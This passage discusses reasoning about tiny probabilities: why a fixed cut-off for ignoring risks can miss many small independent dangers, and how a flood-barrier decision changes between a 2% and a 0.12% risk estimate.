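One response is to ignore probabilities below some limit, such as 1 in 10,000. But a town that did this would ignore 1,000 independent dangers that each had a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening, even though there would be about a 5% chance that at least one happened. It could avoid this by applying the limit to the combined risk, but it would then have to decide which dangers to combine.

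Another response is to check whether the decision depends on the most extreme figures. On the 2% estimate, the barrier is worth building for any loss above £500 million. On the 0.12% estimate, the loss would have to exceed about £8,300 million, and a supporter who relied on that estimate would need good evidence that a flood could do that much damage.
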